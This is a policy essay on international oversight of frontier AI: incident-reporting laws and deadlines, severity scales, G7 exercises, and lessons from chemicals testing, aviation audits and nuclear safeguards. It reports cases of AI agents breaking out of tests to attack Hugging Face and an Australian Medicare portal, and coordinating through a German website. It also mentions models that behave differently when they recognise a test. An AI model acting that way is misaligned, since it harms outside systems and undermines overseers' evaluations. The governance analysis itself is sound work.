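The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. California and New York have their own incident-reporting laws.

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline for the first report |
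|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, by type of harm | The same | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
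| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | The state | 72 hours |
| Australia's planned standards | Incidents, not yet defined | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

These deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of the event or concludes that it was an incident. If they had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, a five-day rule by 17 August and a 15-day rule by 27 August, all well before 10 September. But they couldn't have shortened the first 54 days, when the company apparently didn't know what its agent had done. Shortening that period would take a duty to monitor agents. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

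The definitions in these laws limit them more than the deadlines do. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*), but its definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its narrow scope a mistake.

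Herbosch and Bastians (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's definition covered the attack, but they warn that it may not cover future ones. Developers already have room for interpretation. Between May and July, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as a noticeboard. Independent researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026).

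Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German case to the EU. Asked about it on 7 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, and Swissinfo took this to mean a report on the German website. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that the company had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the German case or another involving a software registry called RubyGems. OpenAI says it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit weaknesses in RubyGems. The later account is more specific and probably right. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI interprets "serious" narrowly. The law isn't clear enough to prove the company wrong, and a developer that judges how serious an event is can therefore decide whether a regulator hears about it.

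### Severity scales and rapid alerts

A shared severity scale would leave developers less room to decide this. The closest thing to one is in the OECD's reporting framework, where the reporter classifies an event as a hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. The form doesn't set numerical thresholds for these levels, such as the number of people hurt or the amount of money lost.

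For example, officials who agreed on the facts of the Medicare case could still classify it differently. Nobody was injured and the portal kept working, so one might call it a hazard. Another might count the intrusion as harm to the government's property and call it an incident. A third, thinking of what an agent with the same abilities could do in a hospital, might call it a "serious hazard". Governments could avoid most of these disagreements by rating the harm that happened separately from the harm that could have followed, with an example for each level. The Medicare case would then score low for actual harm and higher for potential harm.

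Warnings need to go out faster than severity can be rated. According to LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, attackers in 2026 exploited more than 70% of software weaknesses on or before the day they became public, compared with about 20% in 2018. These figures cover all cyberattacks, not just those that use AI. A 15-day deadline may suit an investigation, but it is far too slow for warning others with the same weakness.

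A rapid alert needs far fewer than 29 answers. It has to include which system may have been affected, when, what to check first, and whom to call. OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained most of this and offered a briefing. A list of contact points staffed around the clock, held by every large developer and government, could have saved most of the nine days at almost no cost.

So far, governments have only made statements of intent. The Paris Call signatories agreed to set up early warning systems, and the United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents. Australia may create a firmer duty, though its proposals are not yet law. On 10 November 2026 its government said it would make prompt reporting compulsory, and a parliamentary committee has since called for clear deadlines, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also suggested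 that developers who train models abroad could meet some Australian requirements through the network of AI institutes. Australia would then in effect accept oversight carried out in another country, which is close to mutual recognition.

### Rehearsals in the financial sector

Finance officials have gone further because they already practised together. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2024), which coordinates cybersecurity policy among the members' financial authorities, held an exercise in April 2024 with 23 authorities and some private firms to rehearse a large cyberattack on all the G7 countries. It held another on 18 May 2026 and adopted a long-term plan to hold them more often, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 CROSS BORDER COORDINATION EXERCISE (CBCE)* (2026). "Cyber threats do not respect borders, and neither can our response," said Francis Brooke of the US Treasury. France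 made much the same argument for a high-level group on AI, which the US turned down.

The exercises that the G7 finance ministers approved in Bangkok in October add frontier AI to this routine. The finance authorities will write the scenarios. According to LB.ua, a person familiar with the talks mentioned two possible scenarios, one in which criminals use AI to strengthen a cyberattack and another in which they attack the infrastructure that AI depends on. The Indian Express reported that the authorities will use the results to check their procedures and revise their manuals, and that banks may join some sessions.

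A paper exercise can test people and procedures. In a scenario where payments fail at banks in Milan and Toronto on a Friday evening, the organisers can time how long the news takes to reach the Bank of Japan, see whether two regulators give the public contradictory advice, and find out who has the authority to suspend a service at the weekend. If they repeat the scenario a year later, they can tell whether the times have improved, which is one of the few measures of cooperation in this field that don't depend on what anyone has promised.

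A crisis exercise can't show whether a real AI system would get through a bank's defences, or how likely anyone is to try. Organisers also tend to write scenarios in which the important facts reach the right people. In the Medicare case, they reached a public inbox at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. The G7 authorities would learn more from a scenario that starts with a vague email to a public inbox from an AI developer that is still checking its facts.

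### What one event can prove

A single event can overturn a risk assessment. Suppose one expert puts the chance that an AI agent will break out of a test and attack an outside company at 1% a year, another puts it at 30%, and a minister finds them equally credible. If such an attack happens within the year, the minister should favour the second expert by 30 to 1. If none is reported, the minister should favour the first by only about 1.4 to 1 (99% against 70%), and only if someone would have noticed an attack. Since the Hugging Face incident, no assessor can reasonably treat this kind of attack as hypothetical.

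Incident records are much weaker evidence of how often something happens. A rate is the number of cases divided by the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, and the press rarely reports the second number. OpenAI's internal review covered billions of runs, but dividing a handful of known cases by that total would give a tiny and misleading rate, because many of those runs may have given the agent no reason or opportunity to attack anything, and the review could count only what it detected.

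The way people discovered the 2026 cases also suggests that others remain hidden. Hugging Face noticed the attack against it, OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and outside researchers exposed the cases involving the German website and RubyGems. No government appears to have spotted the agents first in any of the four cases.

Past incidents are even less useful for predicting future ones, because developers replace their models every few months and tighten their controls after a scandal. Governments can't use a record of agents breaking into websites to estimate the chance that a later model will help somebody make a biological weapon. They still depend on tests and risk models for that estimate.

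### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have understandable reasons to keep incidents quiet. An early report may be wrong or, like OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack, incomplete. It may also expose trade secrets, give a regulator evidence for a fine, or reveal an unfixed weakness to criminals. Security agencies may not want to disturb an investigation or reveal how they detected an intrusion. Governments also like to control when incidents are announced. The emails from Canberra show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

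Most of these arguments apply to publishing a report, not to sending it in confidence to the government whose system an agent has entered. OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in August without telling anyone else. Fear of getting facts wrong is not a good reason to wait either, because a first notice can be marked as provisional.

The worry about fines deserves more weight, since a company that expects punishment for reporting has a reason not to look too closely for problems. The Australian committee would bar regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies must give to certain authorities, though regulators could still investigate on their own. This seems reasonable, because although it would give careless developers some protection, incidents would often go undiscovered without it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025),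 which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats anonymity, enforcement and what happens after a report as separate choices, so a government can protect those who report and still make reporting compulsory.

Other countries learn nothing from confidential reports. The Commission would not disclose when it received OpenAI's incident report, so outsiders can't tell whether the company reported on time. Governments could share a short version that gives the model's name, the kind of failure, the dates and the severity, but leaves out the method of attack and the victim's defences. Such a notice could have helped Australia in July, when other OpenAI agents had just attacked Hugging Face and Australian officials did not know that anything had happened to Medicare.

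## Lessons from other fields and the bodies proposed for AI

In other fields, governments already rely on safety work done abroad. Chemicals regulators accept test results from foreign laboratories, auditors from a UN agency grade how governments supervise aviation, and nuclear inspectors count other countries' uranium. Most people who propose an international body for AI have a similar arrangement in mind. These three arrangements depended on stable test methods, access for outsiders, a reason for governments to want the arrangement, and something to count or inspect. AI meets only some of these conditions.

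### Chemical tests that 45 countries accept

A company spends about €21.5 million testing one new pesticide ingredient for its effects on health and the environment, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. If every country insisted on its own tests, the company would pay much of that again in each market. The OECD's system of Mutual Acceptance of Data prevents this. A laboratory has to follow the OECD's Test Guidelines, which describe each test, and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover matters such as calibrating instruments and keeping records. All 38 OECD members then have to accept the data, as do seven other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

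Suppose a Brazilian laboratory measures how much of a new weedkiller is fatal to fish. Under MAD, Japan can't require a repeat of the test, but it can ban the weedkiller because too much of it would drain from rice paddies into rivers. In the pharmacy example, Canada's regulator would accept the Japanese chain's rate of dangerous answers and then apply its own limit. MAD therefore provides mutual recognition for part of the analysis step and leaves the judging step to each country.

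The OECD system for mutual acceptance of chemical safety data took a long time to build. Governments began in 1971 by sharing information on particular substances, such as mercury. By the mid-1970s they realised they couldn't keep up with thousands of new products a year by discussing a few at a time, so they worked on common methods instead. They adopted the binding decision on accepting data in 1981, added rules for monitoring laboratories in 1989, and opened the system to non-members in 1997. Inspectors from other member countries now visit each country's monitoring programme every ten years. Companies can tell the OECD if a country rejects a valid study.

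The OECD estimates that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry a net €309 million a year, mostly through its Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system. Based on surveys of industry, the OECD assumed that without MAD a second country would reject 35% of the test data on new pesticides and on biocides such as disinfectants, and 30% of the data on industrial chemicals. If the true rejection rate were 10% for all three, the net saving would fall to about €88 million, still more than ten times the programme's yearly cost of roughly €8 million.

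AI lacks the first condition, stable methods. A chemical is the same molecule in every laboratory, but the Network's pilot showed that the same AI model can get different scores when the prompt or the limit on output length changes. The Network's guidance of July 2026 resembles the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice more than a Test Guideline, because it covers how evaluators should work and what they should record without prescribing a particular test. Governments could copy the laboratory-practice half of Mutual Acceptance of Data first, inspecting one another's evaluators even while the tests keep changing.

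The economic motive for avoiding duplicate tests is also weaker for AI than for chemicals. Around 1,000 new chemicals enter the market every year, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, so repeating every test would be wasteful. Developers release far fewer frontier models, and repeating tests in the pilot exposed Singapore's scoring error. For now, governments should probably want some duplicate testing of AI.

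A less famous OECD agreement, on new chemicals, may be a better model for the G7 talks. In 1982 member countries decided that governments should have enough information about a new chemical to assess its hazards before it goes on sale, and they then agreed on a minimum set of data. G7 governments could do the same for frontier models without promising to accept anyone's results.

### Audits of governments

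The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states that sets standards for international flights. It began its current audit programme in 1999, after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s. The auditors examine governments, not airlines. They check, for example, whether a country has an up-to-date aviation law, has enough qualified inspectors and investigates accidents properly.

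ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains how the audits are scored. The audits of 2022 to 2024 used 790 standard questions, though some don't apply to every country. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Every question has the same weight, so a missing form could lower the score as much as a missing inspectorate. ICAO therefore flags "significant safety concerns" separately, and it publishes the results on its website.

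Thailand received such a flag on 18 June 2015. Auditors had made 572 findings, 33 of them significant safety concerns, according to *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019), a bulletin from the country's aviation regulator, CAAT. ICAO can't ground a country's airlines, but American regulators then downgraded Thailand too, which limited Thai airlines' flights to and from the United States, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’* (2017). Thailand brought in British advisers and split its aviation department so that the regulator no longer ran airports. ICAO's auditors returned in September 2017, and ICAO lifted the flag on 6 October, according to CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017).

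Thailand's score was still only 65% in 2019. Other countries' scores have risen faster. Nigeria's went from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

The worldwide average score rose more slowly, from 62% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Governments gained almost 10 points on average in the five areas that cover laws, agencies, staff and technical guidance, but fewer than 4 in the three that cover licensing, inspecting and fixing known problems. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 scores had gone up and 39 had gone down. Governments can evidently pass aviation laws faster than they can learn to enforce them, and similar audits for AI would probably show the same pattern.

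An AI version of these audits is feasible in one respect, because the auditors would need access to officials and their records, not to unreleased models. They could ask whether a government may demand test results from a developer, whether its institute can check them, and whether a developer can reach a duty officer at any hour. Asking the last question would have exposed the weakness that delayed OpenAI's warning to Australia. These questions also stay relevant when models change, which partly solves the problem of unstable tests.

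Enforcement would be harder for AI than for aviation. An airline needs permission to land abroad, so foreign regulators can punish poor oversight in its home country. People can use a foreign chatbot without anyone's permission, although a government could require an audit for access to its market. A good average audit result would also mean little if the countries with frontier developers stayed out. ICAO has never audited six of its members, and between 2022 and 2024 it postponed ten activities at the request of the states concerned. None of the six is a major aviation power, whereas an AI programme without the United States would miss most of what it was meant to examine.

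### Counting uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A government declares what material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, and the IAEA (2025) reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 states it covered.

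Those conclusions vary in strength. An "additional protocol" gives the agency wider rights to look for undeclared material in 137 countries. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61, it could conclude this only for the material that governments had declared.

The IAEA's great advantage is that it has a unit to count. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025).

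Iran shows how losing access can prevent inspectors from verifying nuclear material. Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily until Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, after which the government shut them out. On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At 60% enrichment, the level reported in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, that is more than ten significant quantities. The agency had been unable to verify the uranium for about 17 months, compared with its target of one month.

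Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Whether or not that is true, military action followed the IAEA's findings twice in 18 months, and other governments will have noticed. A country that considers its AI laboratories a strategic asset might fear that an inspector's report would help someone attack or copy them. Even so, the IAEA could state to within a kilogram how much nuclear material it could no longer account for, and no AI institute could currently describe the gaps in its own knowledge that precisely.

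Inspectors can't track AI models by weight, as they can uranium. A model is a set of files, and someone can steal a copy without removing the original. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But a chip count measures how much computing someone could do, not whether a model helps people make weapons.

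The political bargain also differs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian technology, while five powers kept theirs, so the IAEA mainly inspects countries that don't have the weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide and are best able to refuse. Countries without frontier developers might accept limits in return for a share of the benefits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) compared AI with nuclear weapons as an arena of competition and called for benefit-sharing, but benefit-sharing offers little to the two countries that already lead.

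### The proposals of September 2026

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal at the UN for an international body to oversee AI development. The appeal came from 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

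*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

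The first request is a little odd, because a company can't make testing mandatory for its competitors. That takes a law, which the signatories could pass at home without waiting for the UN. The word "explore" doesn't commit anyone to creating the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the appeal is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

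The institution would have three different jobs. Setting standards resembles the work of the OECD on chemicals and of ICAO, while verification is closer to the IAEA's work. None of these three bodies offers a clear precedent for convening states when a threshold is reached, and governments would first have to agree on the threshold, which they failed to do after Seoul.

Canada and Germany were the only G7 states to sign at the launch. Of the two, only Canada later signed the Paris Call, which helps explain why it has its own proposal.

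Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his G7 counterparts discussed a "technology stability board" on 22 September that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg. A week earlier, Prime Minister Mark Carney had said that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

Carney and Solomon were describing different kinds of body. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis, brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators. It makes recommendations and reviews whether its members follow them, but it does not examine individual banks and cannot compel a country to act. A faithful copy for AI would compare how governments supervise developers, much as ICAO does for aviation. It would not need access to unreleased models, which Solomon's board would need before every release. There was a similar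 confusion about France's high-level group. The Financial Stability Board also includes both the United States and China, so Carney's model is a poor match for a body that starts in the G7.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised another set of proposals, which the UN Security Council heard on 23 September.

| Speaker | What he proposed | Closest precedent |
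|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | ICAO's common standards |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing weaknesses | The OECD's Test Guidelines |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans that every country could support, such as on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify commitments; common tests for misuse and loss of control | IAEA safeguards |
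| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents, including mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did, and more use of open-source AI | An aircraft's flight recorder |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, so that is the easiest place to start. In Xinhua's account, none of them asked for an international body with the power to stop a release. The executives also had interests in what they proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and could accept common tests more easily than Delangue's demand to share full records. Hugging Face hosts open models and had just been the victim of another company's agents. These interests don't make any of the proposals wrong, but a government should ask the other two companies what they think of each one.

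Some researchers have gone much further and drafted the full text of an international agreement. It would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers could build it safely. They acknowledge that the world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, verification could leak sensitive information, and the agreement could help authoritarian governments. They defend it because they think a race would be even more dangerous. The case for the agreement depends on that judgement, which the scientific reviews have not settled.

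### Four possible hosts

The proposals imply different answers about who should be in charge. The simplest is that each government should assess models itself, with no new body. A government can compel developers on its territory to cooperate, can protect what it learns, and must answer to its voters for the result. The precedents support this view more than its critics admit. The OECD doesn't test chemicals and ICAO doesn't license airlines, because both rely on competent national authorities to do so. An international body for AI could do little until more countries had such authorities.

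Supporters of a small group can also cite the chemicals case. MAD began among governments with similar laws and a habit of working together, and it admitted outsiders once the rules worked. G7 countries, or the signatories of the Paris Call, could likewise settle on a method without having to negotiate every detail with a government that disagrees about the purpose, and then admit any country that meets the standard.

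A US–China arrangement would directly involve the countries with the leading developers. Many Americans fear that restraint would give China an advantage, but there is much less reason for that fear if both sides accept the same limit and can check it. According to Fortune (2026), some experts recommend a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and mutual constraint. Such a deal would also need the consent of only two governments. Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

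The best argument for a universal UN body is that everyone is exposed to the risks. If rules apply only in some countries, developers and investors can favour the others, and governments may loosen their rules to attract them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned of such a "race to the bottom" in remarks reported in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) shows that nearly every state, including bitter rivals, can belong to one technical agency and submit to its audits.

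Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want the UN to assemble a common baseline from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the ISO and NIST standards. They also propose that a few countries run joint trials of AI products under different national rules and publish what they learn. The plan is sensible partly because so much of it could go ahead without a new institution.

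Advocates of a small group argue that China would slow it down and that members could not share sensitive results in front of Chinese officials. Advocates of the UN and of a bilateral deal reply that Chinese models will be used worldwide whether or not China helps to write the tests. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system has worked for more than 40 years without China as an adherent, but the OECD warns that the system could lose influence as production moves to non-members, including China. A small AI testing group could therefore begin without China, but leaving China out would do more harm each year if Chinese developers keep gaining users.

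The need for secrecy is the strongest objection to a universal body. An agency with staff from many rival states is a poor place to keep instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. National assessment protects such secrets best, followed by assessment by a pair or small group of allies. But, as with the Network's joint tests, the objection applies mainly to the most dangerous work. ICAO-style audits of governments would require few such secrets.

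A national institute can start testing quickly because it doesn't have to wait for diplomats to agree on an agenda. The UN's critics can point out that an IPCC cycle takes years. A small membership doesn't guarantee speed either, since OECD governments took a decade to get from their first work on chemicals to the decision on data. A bilateral deal could be the quickest option, but a single trade dispute could end it. National assessment is fast only for the government that does it, while others wait, as Washington's G7 partners are doing.

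The UN's supporters have the stronger argument on including developing countries, because under the other three arrangements most countries would receive conclusions about models they had no part in testing. Delangue warned the Security Council about an imbalance of power "between a few countries and the rest of the world". Brazil, India and South Africa are now full participants in the OECD's MAD system, but they joined after OECD members had written its main rules.

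Critics of the UN can reply that taking part in meetings doesn't give anyone the ability to test a model. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose a trust fund, similar to the IPCC's, to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society take part. This would improve the discussion, but it wouldn't train evaluators. Judging by ICAO's figures, that takes a lot of work. In its western and central African region, the average score for inspecting and monitoring the aviation industry rose by 14 points in ten years, to only 48%. The Call's demand for access to "scientific capacity" in all regions addresses this better than a vote would, but its signatories did not say who would pay.

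These positions are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. National institutes could do the testing, a small group could agree on methods and inspect one another's evaluators, and a UN body could run incident reporting and audit how governments supervise AI. Only verified limits on what the leading developers may build would have to wait for agreement between the United States and China. American participation is the weak point, because without access to the leading models, even the best-designed group would mostly be testing models that anyone can download.

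### How far the comparisons hold

The field that someone compares AI to often determines which institution they propose. Comparing AI to uranium suggests a treaty and inspectors, while comparing it to banking suggests that supervisors should meet regularly and share information. Both comparisons are partly true, so neither is enough to decide which body to build. They are more useful for identifying the conditions that a proposal depends on.

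The three precedents are also a biased sample, because all are famous and lasted. Governments must have tried and abandoned other arrangements, which left fewer reports to learn from. A study of those failures might show that some had the same conditions and collapsed anyway.

It is hard to know how much even the surviving institutions achieved. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents with the number that would have happened at the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999, given the growth in traffic. The gap is large, but ICAO credits better technology and other safety measures as well as its audits. Annual figures are also inconclusive. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, mainly because one crash killed 260 people, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The IAEA's effect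 is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how many bombs governments would have built without it.

Time is another difference. The treaty that created ICAO dates from 1944, and the agency launched its audit programme 55 years later, when airlines and regulators had long experience of what makes aircraft crash. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months. Some of those models also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise in testing chemicals such as weedkiller.

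Some differences favour AI, however. Ten institutes can examine identical copies of a model at the same time, if the developer lets them. They can also record everything an agent did and repeat the task with one setting changed, whereas an air accident investigator has only one crash to study.
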